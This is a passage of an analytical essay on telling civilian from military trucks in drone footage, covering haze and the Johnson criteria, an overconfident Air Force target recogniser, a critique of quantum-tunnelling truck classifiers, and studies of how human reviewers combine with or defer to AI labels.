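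Suitable pictures are still scarce. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) found that most datasets consist mainly of pictures taken in good weather, with very few taken at night or in heavy rain, fog or snow. Many also come from a few places, such as Chinese cities or a single American campus. Armed forces may have better data, although Project Maven's trouble with snow suggests they don't always have enough.

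### How much detail a person needs

In 1958, John Johnson devised a way to estimate whether an observer could make out an object through an imaging system. In modern terms, the Johnson criteria give the number of pixels that must fall across a target's smaller dimension for an observer to have a 50% chance of success. The last column below shows the results for a truck 2.5 m wide.

| Task | Example | Pixels needed | Ground covered by one pixel |
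|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | 2 | 125 cm |
| Recognition | It's a vehicle, not a person | 8 | 31 cm |
| Identification | It's friend or foe | 12.8 | 20 cm |

Johnson's "identification" is a visual task, and positive identification in the legal and military sense requires more. By Johnson's numbers, if a crew can only just identify a truck on camera at 1 km, it can detect that truck at 6.4 km. Between those distances, the crew can see that something is there but cannot tell whose it is.

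The criteria describe good conditions. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch note in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* that later models account better for weather, scene content and object placement, and that there seems to have been little testing of how much observers differ. In haze, moving away from the truck reduces its contrast as well as the number of pixels across it. Going from 300 m to 600 m with the same lens halves the pixel count and, in 1 km visibility, cuts the contrast to a third.

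Even in clear weather, people find it harder to recognise vehicles on thermal video. In one experiment, twelve people watched simulated drone footage of a sunny landscape and looked for a particular vehicle among eight military types. They did worse with the thermal camera than with the visible-light camera, and worse when the camera swept the ground at 12 metres per second than at 8. Whether the vehicles were 400 m or 520 m away made no significant difference, but the range was narrow and the group small, so this doesn't show that distance is unimportant.

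Twelve people then tried to name all eight vehicles on thermal video from 400 m. They were right between 67% and 100% of the time, depending on the vehicle. They confused some armoured vehicles of similar shape, and also mistook a Ural-4320 fuel truck for a Ural-4320 ammunition truck. The two trucks share a cab and chassis but differ in what is mounted on the back, which can also be most of the visible difference between an army truck and a commercial one. The experimenters included no civilian vehicles, so they could not measure how often people would mistake one for a military vehicle.

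Searching a large scene is harder than naming a vehicle that is already circled. Rhodes, Cowley and colleagues (*Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images*, 2021) gave 417 online workers a thumbnail of an object, such as a small vehicle or a helicopter, and asked them to mark everything of the same type in a satellite image. The workers found 68% of the targets, and 34% of their marks were wrong. A second experiment with 249 people gave similar results, 72% and 27%.

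Target size mattered most. The chance of finding a target passed 90% only when the target covered about 100 by 100 pixels, far more than Johnson's 12.8. The comparison isn't exact, because Johnson's observers knew roughly what they were looking for, while Rhodes's workers had to decide things like whether a van counted as the same type as a sedan. But a crew scanning a busy road is more like Rhodes's workers.

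The number of targets also affected the errors. When an image contained only one target, 57% of the objects people marked were wrong, compared with 36% when it contained two. Rhodes and colleagues suggest that people expected more targets than there were and kept looking until they found some. This resembles the base-rate problem with software, and it would be worst on a road with hardly any military traffic. The workers weren't trained analysts and typically spent about eight seconds on an image, so a professional crew should do better, though how much better is unknown.

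### Why the trucks begin to look alike

In the second of those experiments, people did better when the object in the scene was clear and matched the colour of the thumbnail, but the colour match did not significantly affect how difficult they thought the task was. They were apparently relying on colour without quite realising it, and colour is one of the first things haze removes.

The haze equation applies separately to the red, green and blue parts of a picture. Because the veil is nearly grey, every colour drifts towards the same grey. At 600 m in 1 km visibility, a bright red cab and an olive-green one have each lost 90% of their colour. Small markings, company names, ladders, aerials and the folds of a canvas cover fade too. They take up few pixels, and many had little contrast to begin with.

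The cab's shape and the number of axles stay visible longer. The overall outline, the movement and, on a thermal camera, the warm engine stay visible longest, but civilian and military trucks share these features. Both often have a box behind a cab, and armies buy many of their trucks from the same manufacturers as haulage firms do. Haze hides the evidence that a truck is civilian, so the observer has to rely on what they expect to see.

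An intelligence report about a convoy might lead a person to expect military vehicles, and a classifier's training pictures can bias it in the same way. A network with only two categories, such as the truck classifier in the next section, must choose one of them, so if the grey blobs in its training set were mostly army trucks, it will tend to label a grey blob "military". In fog, a "can't tell" option would be more useful than another few points of accuracy, provided the crew didn't treat that answer as permission to guess.

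### A recogniser that was confidently wrong

A change of camera angle, like haze, can make a picture differ enough from the training images to cause recognition errors, as the US Air Force discovered with an experimental target recogniser. The often-repeated story comes from Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the article in its news round-up of 13 December that year.

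The software first performed well on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Its stated confidence was 90%, but it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Simpson.

Simpson blamed the training data. From the side, a missile on its launcher looks like a long shape on wheels. From above, the wheels are hidden and the proportions change, so the patterns the network had learned may not have been in the new picture. Engineers call software brittle when it fails like this outside a narrow set of conditions. A driverless-car company can fix the problem by collecting more pictures of pedestrians, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle are much harder to get. Developers increasingly use artificial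 images to fill the gap, which again raises the question of how well these match real ones.

The evidence is one general's summary of one test. Defense One doesn't give the number of images or explain what counted as a correct answer. The angle and the number of missiles both changed, so the angle may not explain the whole drop. The 25% figure shouldn't be quoted as the accuracy of military target recognition in general. The test is important because of the gap between 25% accuracy and 90% confidence. A reviewer who took the confidence at face value would expect ten errors in a hundred labels and get about 75. Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't have been much protection either, because wrong labels were getting high scores.

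The haze benchmarks can't show whether fog causes the same overconfidence, because they use average precision, which depends only on the order of a detector's scores. If every score rose from around 0.4 to around 0.9 in the same order, average precision would not change, but a crew reading the scores would become far too sure. Anyone testing software for use in bad weather should therefore measure calibration separately at each level of haze.

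Reviewers can also prepare for errors that testers have already found. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 video demonstration in which a company executive boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. But soldiers would have no reason to suspect a mistake that never came up in testing, according to the article, which covers a report by the UN's disarmament research institute.

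This complicates the most natural response to a doubtful picture, which is to move the drone. In the earlier example, moving from 600 m to 300 m would triple the surviving contrast, and a new angle might reveal a company name or an open load bed. This would almost certainly help the person reviewing the label, but the classifier might become less accurate if it wasn't trained on that view, and its score might not drop when its accuracy does.

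## A neural network for telling civilian from military trucks

In *Quantum-Cognitive Tunnelling Neural Networks for Military-Civilian Vehicle Classification and Sentiment Analysis*, Maksimovic, Bohdanets and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to tell civilian trucks from military ones, which the Army's smoke tests didn't require software to do. One of the co-authors, the physicist Ivan Maksymov, then developed the idea on his own in *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026), which treats a truck seen through fog, smoke or rain as an optical illusion, a picture that can be seen in two ways.

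Maksymov, who comes from Ukraine, wants the work to protect civilians in "kill zones", areas that drones patrol continuously and where crews may treat any moving vehicle as a target. There is little evidence that this network helps protect them.

### Same chassis, same cab

Military and civilian trucks are hard to tell apart when they come from makers such as Kamaz in Russia, Tatra in the Czech Republic and Iveco in Italy. According to Maksimovic and colleagues, the two versions share a chassis and the general look of the cab.

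The remaining differences between civilian and military trucks are mostly paint and equipment. Maksymov mentions protective grids, antennas and missile mounts, but a plain army cargo truck may carry none of them. Even a sharp picture of a Kamaz with a canvas cover may therefore lack the information needed to classify it, whichever network is used.

Civilian trucks that an army has taken over are even harder to identify. Maksymov deliberately leaves them out and doubts that any near-term technology could identify them reliably.

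### A truck as an optical illusion

The comparison starts from the Necker cube, a line drawing of a wire cube. People who stare at it see one face in front and then, although the drawing hasn't changed, the opposite face. Some researchers model this switching with quantum cognition, which borrows the mathematics of quantum mechanics to describe human judgement. In its notation, the viewer's state is

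ψ = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1

Here |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the two readings of the cube, and |α|² and |β|² are the probabilities that the viewer reports each one. If neither probability is 1, the state is a "superposition" of both readings. For trucks, the two readings are "military" and "civilian".

Quantum cognition doesn't require the brain to be a quantum object. Maksymov distinguishes it from theories of the "quantum mind", which do make a physical claim about the brain and which he calls speculative. *Cognition in Superposition* (Maksymov, 2025) explains that the network runs on a classical computer and uses no quantum bits. *Transforming Traditional Neural Networks into Neuromorphic Quantum-Cognitive Models* (Maksimovic and Maksymov, 2025) teaches readers to build such networks on an ordinary laptop.

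The analogy has a flaw that matters for targeting. A Necker cube has no correct reading because the drawing fits both cubes equally well, whereas a truck in fog is either civilian or military and looks ambiguous because information is missing. The crew can sometimes get that information by waiting or moving the drone. Software that imitates the flickering of human perception might describe the crew's uncertainty quite well without reducing it.

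### Tunnelling as an activation function

Each neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function to the total to get its output. The usual choice is ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Maksymov replaces ReLU with the probability that an electron gets through an energy barrier. In this effect, called quantum tunnelling, an electron sometimes passes through a barrier it doesn't have the energy to get over, as if a ball thrown at a wall too high for it sometimes turned up on the other side.

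The formula appears in the first paper on the method, Maksymov (2024), in *Quantum-tunnelling deep neural network for optical illusion recognition*. If *ε* is the electron's energy as a fraction of the barrier's height, and *d* is a measure of the barrier's thickness, then for *ε* below 1 the probability is

T = 1 / [1 + sinh²(d√(1 − ε)) / (4ε(1 − ε))]

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. Above 1, an ordinary sine replaces sinh, and *ε* − 1 replaces 1 − *ε*. The neuron's total input plays the part of the energy. The table compares the outputs, taking the barrier's height as 1. Maksymov used a thickness of 0.5 for the Necker cube in 2024, and the thicker barrier is added for comparison.

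| Total input | ReLU | Tunnelling, d = 0.5 | Tunnelling, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | Less than 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.97 | Nearly 1 |

In the software, "quantum tunnelling" means a differently shaped curve, whose output never exceeds 1, while ReLU's grows without limit. The sigmoid, a much older activation function, also stays between 0 and 1. When Maksymov compared all three on optical illusions in 2024, the sigmoid network's results were closer to the tunnelling network's than the ReLU network's were. The sigmoid might do just as well on trucks, but the truck papers compare the tunnelling network only with ReLU.

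The last layer is also ordinary. It uses the same formula that gave the score of 0.80 in the first section. Almost any two-category classifier produces outputs between 0 and 1, though Maksymov calls such an output a superposition.

### The pictures and the repeated outputs

Maksimovic and colleagues took their civilian trucks from CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories. They added 1,860 pictures of military vehicles from open sources and converted them to the same 32-by-32-pixel format. A truck 8 m long and 3 m high that fills such a picture from side to side is only 12 pixels high, slightly below the 12.8 pixels that the Johnson criteria require for identification. A person would also find these pictures hard, though because of their small size rather than haze.

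The 2025 network was Bayesian, so training gave each weight an average and a spread instead of a single value. To classify a picture, the program draws a set of weights at random, computes the output, repeats this many times and averages the results. Maksimovic and Maksymov used 50 draws when they tried the method on pictures of clothing.

In 2026 Maksymov instead plotted the repeated outputs for one truck as a probability that shifts between "civilian" and "military" over time. An ordinary trained network, though, gives the same output for the same picture every time. In the 2024 cube experiment, Maksymov ran the program 40 times, each time with new random weights, and plotted the 40 outputs in order. He says only that the truck procedure was analogous. If it worked the same way, the plot shows how the outputs of slightly different networks varied for one truck, and their order along the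 "time" axis has no meaning.

A group of networks like this, called an ensemble, is a sensible way to find doubtful cases. Suppose that 38 of 40 networks label one truck civilian, but only 22 label another civilian. A crew should look much harder at the second truck. Maksymov converts each output to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5 and takes the majority answer, but the vote count would be more useful to a crew.

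Someone would still have to test how often a given split of votes is right. Thirty votes out of 40 needn't mean a 75% chance of being right, especially when all the networks learned from the same pictures and probably share the same faults. The network's confidence also depends partly on the barrier's thickness, which has nothing to do with the truck. On the Necker cube, a thicker barrier lowered the peak probabilities to about 0.85, and a still thicker one brought the two readings closer together until Maksymov trained the network for longer.

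The published plots show one civilian and one military truck. The outputs favoured the correct category for both, with more in-between values for the military truck. Maksymov infers that military trucks are more "illusion-like" because of their added equipment. That may be true, but one truck of each type is too small a sample to establish it.

### What 99% accuracy means here

Maksimovic and colleagues report that the network's training accuracy peaked at 99.06% and averaged about 92.13% after epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures). The average is the fairer number because the peak reflects only the best moment of a long run.

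Both numbers were measured on pictures the network had trained on, and a network can do well on those by memorising them. A network for colour pictures of this size would have about 1.6 million weights if it had 512 hidden neurons, as in the tutorial by Maksimovic and Maksymov. That is more than 800 weights for every military picture. A drone crew needs to know the accuracy on new pictures, which Maksimovic and colleagues don't give for trucks. The omission is strange, because the tutorial does give it for handwritten digits (98.3%, against 98.7% in training).

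The mix of pictures may also make the result look better than it is. CIFAR-10 contains 6,000 trucks. If the team used all of them with the 1,860 military pictures, a program that labelled everything "civilian" would be right 76% of the time. Maksimovic and colleagues don't state how many civilian pictures they used, or how often the network mislabelled each kind of vehicle. The more serious omission for people on the road is the false-positive rate, which is how often the network labelled civilian trucks as military.

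Suppose the software's 92.13% accuracy held for new pictures of both military and civilian vehicles, which is a generous assumption. On the road described in the first section, where 50 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it would flag about 46 military vehicles and 75 civilian ones as military, so 62% of its flags would be wrong.

Maksimovic and colleagues also state that their network outperformed a standard one with the same number of hidden neurons. But the standard network lacked both tunnelling and Bayesian averaging over random weights, so the averaging could account for some or all of the advantage.

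The standard network was also a weak baseline. It was fully connected, so its design didn't account for which pixels are next to each other. A convolutional network detects small patterns, such as an edge or a wheel, across the whole picture. Maksimovic and Maksymov acknowledge in their tutorial that convolutional networks suit images better, and *Real-Time Military Vehicle Classification via Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Sachenko, Derysh and colleagues, uses them for military vehicles. Nobody fielding a truck classifier would choose between the two networks the team compared. Maksymov wrote in 2025 that cognitive AI systems "still need to demonstrate clear advantage".

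### Differences other than the truck

The civilian pictures came from CIFAR-10, which dates from 2009, while the team collected the military pictures separately, with current wars in mind. The two collections may differ in sharpness, colour, background and how the originals were shrunk. A network could score very well by learning to tell the collections apart, without learning anything useful about trucks.

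The military vehicles also included tanks, so part of the task was to tell a tank from a truck. That is far easier than telling a military Kamaz truck from a civilian one, and the overall accuracy doesn't separate the easy cases from the hard ones.

The network may have relied on such differences, and the team reports no test that would rule this out. One test would be to blank out the vehicle in each picture. If the network still gave the right label, it must have been using the background. A better test would be to photograph the military and civilian versions of the same truck with the same drone, on the same road, in the same weather.

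The experiments don't include bad weather. Maksimovic and colleagues don't mention fog, smoke or rain. Maksymov's 2026 paper mentions all three only in a single caption, below computer-generated pictures of Kamaz trucks, as conditions in which even a trained operator might misidentify the trucks. The optical illusion in the fog motivated his work, but he reports no accuracy for pictures degraded by weather. Anyone with the network and its pictures could start by adding artificial haze and recording how quickly the accuracy drops, and whether the network's confidence drops with it.

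The images in CIFAR-10 also differ from drone footage in viewpoint. Many of the trucks were photographed close up from the ground, while a drone films from above and at a distance. Maksimovic and Maksymov have proposed an experiment with several cameras at different angles, and wrote in 2025 that they were working on the pictures for it.

### The red fire truck

Both the tunnelling network and the standard one labelled red civilian trucks as military, a mistake that is more informative than the accuracy figures. Maksymov's published examples include a fire truck and a truck with a red cab.

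Maksimovic and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Some of the military training pictures show tanks or self-propelled guns firing, with a bright red flame. Since a fire truck is mostly red, its color would then push the output towards "military", as sand did in the example in the first section.

They describe this as a human-like association, since people connect red with danger. This is unconvincing, because a person who finds red alarming still recognises a fire engine. The network learned a correlation between a colour and a label, and the standard network learned it too, so tunnelling isn't the reason. The error is better understood as an example of the problem with the pictures, because it suggests that the network did rely on details that don't make a vehicle military.

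It would also be a terrible error in practice, because fire engines drive towards places that have just been hit, where drones are likely to be watching. Developers could reduce the problem by removing the pictures with flames, adding more red civilian vehicles, or changing the colours at random during training.

### Are human-like mistakes better mistakes?

The main claim for the tunnelling network is that its mistakes look more reasonable to a person than the standard network's. According to Maksymov, the civilian trucks it labelled military tended to have dark cabs or pull long green loads that could pass for missiles. The standard network mislabelled trucks with white cabs, which armies seldom use. He accepts that the dataset is too small for firm conclusions but says he saw the same pattern in other tests.

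The claim comes from an experiment in *Quantum-Cognitive Neural Networks*, in which Maksimovic and Maksymov (2024) compared the two types of network on 50 small grey test images of clothes. Some of the confusions were understandable, such as trousers labelled as a dress. But on ankle boots the standard network scored 100% and the tunnelling network 92.4%, and the tunnelling network's wrong outputs included "coat", "pullover" and "trouser", although hardly anyone would mistake an ankle boot for a coat. Maksimovic and Maksymov nonetheless concluded that the tunnelling network was closer to human perception, based on their own reasoning about which clothes look alike rather than tests with human participants.

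The truck examples have the same weakness. The researchers chose a few mistakes and judged them knowing which network had made each one. It would be fairer to shuffle the mistakes and ask strangers to rate them without that knowledge. Better still, people could label the same pictures, and the researchers could count how often each network mislabeled the trucks that people mislabeled. Maksimovic and colleagues propose a trial along these lines, with time limits like those drone operators face, but hadn't run it when they published. Haze would also reduce the difference between white and dark cabs, so the trial would need hazy pictures to be relevant to fog.

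If the trial confirmed the claim, reviewers would find the software easier to understand. A reviewer who knows that dark cabs and long green loads cause errors knows when to take a second look, and being able to anticipate how a system behaves is one of the conditions for a good team described earlier. Bizarre mistakes could also lead reviewers to disregard the software even when it is right.

But a reviewer is there to catch mistakes, and human-like mistakes are the hardest for a human to catch. If a tanker's green cylinder looks like a missile to both the software and the reviewer, the review achieves nothing. Such correlated errors are especially dangerous because the agreement may make the crew more confident. By contrast, a reviewer can probably reject a "military" label on a white-cabbed delivery truck at a glance, at least in clear weather. For preventing wrongful strikes, this objection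 seems stronger than the argument for human-like errors.

Mistakes can also be predictable without being human-like, as with the fire truck. Reviewers warned about red trucks can expect the mistake, and few would make it themselves. A human-machine team can cope with such errors much more easily than with errors that the human and the machine both make. Imitating people makes more sense if the aim is to replace them, and in 2024 Maksimovic and Maksymov hoped that simulated human judgement would reduce the reliance on human operators.

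Participants in the proposed trial would only label pictures, so the trial wouldn't show which kind of mistake is safer. To show that, participants would also have to review labels from both networks, so that the researchers could count how many civilian trucks were still marked "military" after the review.

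## Combining human and machine judgements of the same noisy image

How much a human reviewer can add to a classifier's accuracy depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Researchers can measure this overlap by showing people and software the same degraded images. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) did this in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* and worked out when combining the two judgements improves accuracy. Complementarity ordinarily means that a human-machine pair is more accurate than either member alone.

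### People and networks on 4,800 pictures

The team took 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, including cars, trucks, boats and bears, and distorted each one at four strengths to make 4,800 pictures. Any picture can be broken down into wave patterns of light and dark, and the distortion shifted each wave by a random amount. This breaks up outlines but largely preserves contrast. Haze does nearly the opposite, so the results apply only loosely to fog.

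Each of 145 people labelled 200 pictures and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks, each in four versions with different amounts of training on distorted pictures, gave every picture a score for each of the 16 categories.

People and networks often failed on different pictures. All six people who saw certain distorted cars labelled them correctly and with high confidence, while at most one of the five networks did. The reverse was true for some boats and ovens. Scores correlated at about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

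Steyvers and colleagues combined the judgements with a Bayesian model, which treats each answer as evidence and weighs it by its reliability. The model assumes that a person and a network each have a hidden score for every category. The score is usually highest for the correct category but includes random error, and their errors may be correlated. The model uses pictures with known answers to estimate how reliable each is and how strongly their errors are correlated. For a new picture, it then finds the category that best explains the person's label and confidence together with the network's 16 scores. A label the person is confident in can outweigh network scores that only slightly favour another category, and strong network scores can outweigh a label the person is unsure of.

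Confidence helped much more on the worst pictures.

| Information the model used | Correct, least noise | Correct, most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Labels and both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| All of these, plus each side's typical errors by category | 93.3% | 74.8% |

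A crew that sees only a box and the word "military" is in the situation shown in the first row, and is most disadvantaged by it in bad visibility. But the model learned how far to trust confidence from pictures with the same kind of noise and known answers. A crew watching a foggy road has no known answers to learn from, and the Air Force recogniser that was 90% confident and 25% accurate would have misled the model badly.

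### When merging pays

The accuracy of the merged pair rises with a quantity *r*:

r = (1/σ) × √[(a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ·a_H·a_M) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here *a_H* is the average amount by which the person's score for the correct category exceeds their scores for the wrong ones, and *a_M* is the same for the machine. The size of the random error is *σ*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two members' scores. The first two terms under the root add the members' contributions. The third subtracts the overlap, because two members who share an error provide less evidence than two whose errors are independent. Dividing by 1 − ρ² restores some of what was subtracted, because a model that accounts for a shared error can partly cancel it.

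With two categories, such as civilian and military, the formula for accuracy reduces to Φ(r/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies it to a person who is right 90% of the time.

| Machine alone | Pair, ρ = 0 | Pair, ρ = 0.4 | Pair, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.5% | 93.7% | 91.8% |
| 80% | 93.7% | 90.8% | 90.0% |

A machine that is right 70% of the time would add almost nothing at a correlation of 0.4. In general, combining two members' judgements gives no gain over the better member when the ratio of the weaker member's *a* to the stronger member's equals *ρ*. An ideal method of combining them never does worse than the better member alone, because it can ignore the other one.

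Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" for something harder, in which the human-machine pair must also beat a pair of people and a pair of machines. This is a sensible standard for an armed force, which could hire a second analyst instead of buying software. For two people the formula becomes

r = (a_H/σ) × √[2 / (1 + ρ_HH)]

where *ρ_HH* is the correlation between them, and two machines have a formula of the same form. The mixed pair wins if its *r* is larger than both of the others.

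A person paired with a machine outperforms both two people and two machines only when the person and the machine are about equally accurate. With correlations close to those in the experiment (0.33 for the mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two machines), a person who is right 90% of the time in a two-category task needs a machine that is right between about 84% and 96% of the time. AlexNet, the weakest partner in the experiment, was sometimes not accurate enough, and a second person was then more useful. Within that range, a machine that is less accurate than a person can still be a better partner than a second person.

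The band would probably be narrower for trucks. A bear and an oven differ in many ways, so a person and a network can recognise them by different features. A civilian Kamaz and a military one have far fewer visible differences, especially in haze.

### A reviewer on the road with 1,000 vehicles

In the experiment, the people never saw the networks' labels, and a computer combined the two sets of judgements. A drone crew's reviewer usually sees the software's label before deciding. The example road in the first section, where the software flags 45 of 50 military vehicles and 95 of 950 civilian ones, gives an idea of how much this difference matters.

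Suppose a reviewer correctly judges 80% of civilian vehicles and 80% of military ones, and looks only at the 140 vehicles the software flagged as military. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's, the reviewer rejects 76 of the 95 false flags, leaving 19 civilian vehicles marked as military. The reviewer also wrongly rejects 9 of the 45 correct flags. Together with the 5 military vehicles the software missed, this leaves 14 unrecognised.

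If the reviewer forms the same opinions but yields to the software in 60% of the disagreements, the reviewer rejects only about 30 false flags, and 65 remain. Yielding keeps the flags on about 5 military vehicles that the reviewer would have dismissed, but it also leaves about 46 more civilian vehicles marked as military.

Fog can do as much damage even if the reviewer never yields to the machine. If it hides the details that both rely on and the reviewer rejects only 30% of the false flags, about 67 remain. If the reviewer also yields 60% of the time, about 84 remain.

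| | Civilian vehicles marked military | Military vehicles missed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 95 | 5 | 90% |
| Reviewer alone, judging all 1,000 | 190 | 10 | 80% |
| Pair, independent reviewer | 19 | 14 | 97% |
| Pair, reviewer yields in 60% of disagreements | 65 | 9 | 93% |
| Pair in fog, reviewer rejects 30% of false flags | 67 | Not computable | Not computable |

The harm in fog depends on how many correct flags the reviewer rejects, which can't be worked out from the 30% figure. The software would also probably produce more false flags in fog than the 95 in the example.

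All these rates, including the 60%, are invented, although the drone simulation in the next section measured how often people yield. The 80% is close to a rate found in face recognition. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, gave 801 untrained people pairs of faces, most of which commercial software had wrongly scored as similar enough to match. The reviewers saw no machine label and caught 79% to 91% of these errors. They caught the fewest among the pairs the software had scored as most alike.

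Raising the software's threshold protects civilians less than one might hope, because the false flags that remain are the civilian vehicles that look most like military ones, and the reviewer is more likely to get those wrong too. The total number of misidentifications may well still fall, but a reviewer's rejection rate measured at a threshold of 0.5 will probably overstate the rate at 0.9.

### Why pairs often do worse than their better member

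An ideal combination of human and machine judgements does at least as well as the better of the two alone, but people who decide after seeing a machine's output often do worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

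On average, combinations of human and machine did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which would be a loss of about 2 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. But the combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. This second comparison matters to an armed force that has to keep a person in the decision for legal reasons.

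The results varied greatly between experiments, depending largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination outperformed them by an effect size of 0.46, but where the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that the meta-analysis describes, AI identified 73% of bird pictures correctly, people 81%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, AI scored 73%, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

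A drone reviewer may therefore be a useful check in clear air but a poor one in fog, if fog hurts the reviewer more than the software. Results were also worse than average (−0.27) for tasks that involve choosing between fixed options, as a reviewer does. They were better (0.19) for creating content, such as text or pictures, but that figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

This average doesn't contradict the experiment with noisy images, because in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, point out that the gains from having a computer combine independent judgements are well documented.

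They also reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went. Those conditions had an average effect of 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger where the AI also explained its output (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

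If feedback does help, drone crews are badly placed to benefit from it. After the Kabul strike, the military took more than two weeks to withdraw its claim about the car, and crews may never learn who was in most of the vehicles they watch. Training on recorded footage of known vehicles could provide this feedback, provided the footage included civilian vehicles that the software had flagged.

Later results are mixed. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with help from a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the two benchmarks without that collaboration. But managing stock is very different from recognising trucks. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, cite a healthcare review in which AI often improved clinicians' performance but strong complementarity was rare.

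The test closest to a drone crew's work gave the most worrying result. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) had people carry out drone surveillance in low light in virtual reality, with cues from an AI that was sometimes wrong, and combined the answers of up to eight people by majority vote. Groups of eight were correct 99% of the time when the cue was right but only 42.6% of the time when it was wrong, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

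Adding reviewers slightly lowered accuracy from the 46.5% that two people had achieved. Majority votes work when people make different mistakes, but here the same wrong cue had misled most of them. Giving more weight to confident people raised accuracy only to 54.4%. Weights based on brain signals recorded before each answer raised it to 68.3%, still below the best individual's 82.6%. The experiment was designed as a worst case, so it doesn't show how often a real system would mislead a whole crew. But it gives reason to doubt that an analyst, a pilot and a commander who all see the same label provide three independent checks.

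### Recording the human judgement first

The obvious way to keep a reviewer from yielding to the software is to have them label the vehicle before they see its answer. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calls this a sequential arrangement, as opposed to a concurrent one, in which the advice appears together with the problem.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which 86 people first decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants saw the software's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their minds. The software alone was right 92.5% of the time, and people using this procedure were right 93.17% of the time, a tiny gain. The procedure did not do significantly better than showing the software's answer from the start.

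The procedure helped people resist wrong advice. When the software contradicted a correct first answer, people kept their answer 84% of the time. But in 26% of the software's errors, the person had already made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. Overall, people's final answers matched the software's wrong answers in 2.8% of decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw its answers immediately.

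On the road with 1,000 vehicles, these silent agreements cover the 19 civilian vehicles that even an independent reviewer marks as military, or the 67 in fog. A review triggered only by disagreement would miss all of them. For targeting, it would be safer to require a second look at every vehicle that both members call military, since those are the ones a crew might strike.

Letting people ask for advice did not solve the problem either. In another face experiment, participants asked for the software's answer in about 27% of cases. They tended to ask when they were unsure, and then followed the answer whether it was right or wrong.

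*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a larger effect among student teachers. Participants read classroom scenarios and chose a response and a reason for it. When the AI's advice was misleading, those who had recorded their own judgement first had 1.9 times the odds of getting both right, compared with those who had not. When the advice was good, their odds were 0.82 times those of the other group (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). When the machine is right, the procedure might therefore leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it substantially.

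Rejecting a correct label can also kill civilians. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A crew that commits to "hostile" before seeing the machine's answer could make the same error.

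Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify a target, then reconsider after seeing advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately than members of the public of similar age and education did, but the study can't establish that military training caused the difference. It also doesn't show how answering before seeing the advice affected the results, because everyone did so.

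### Confidence, and passing doubtful cases to a person

In the meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, even though a calibrated score should help a reviewer decide how much weight to give a label. The face-matching participants did no better with similarity scores either.

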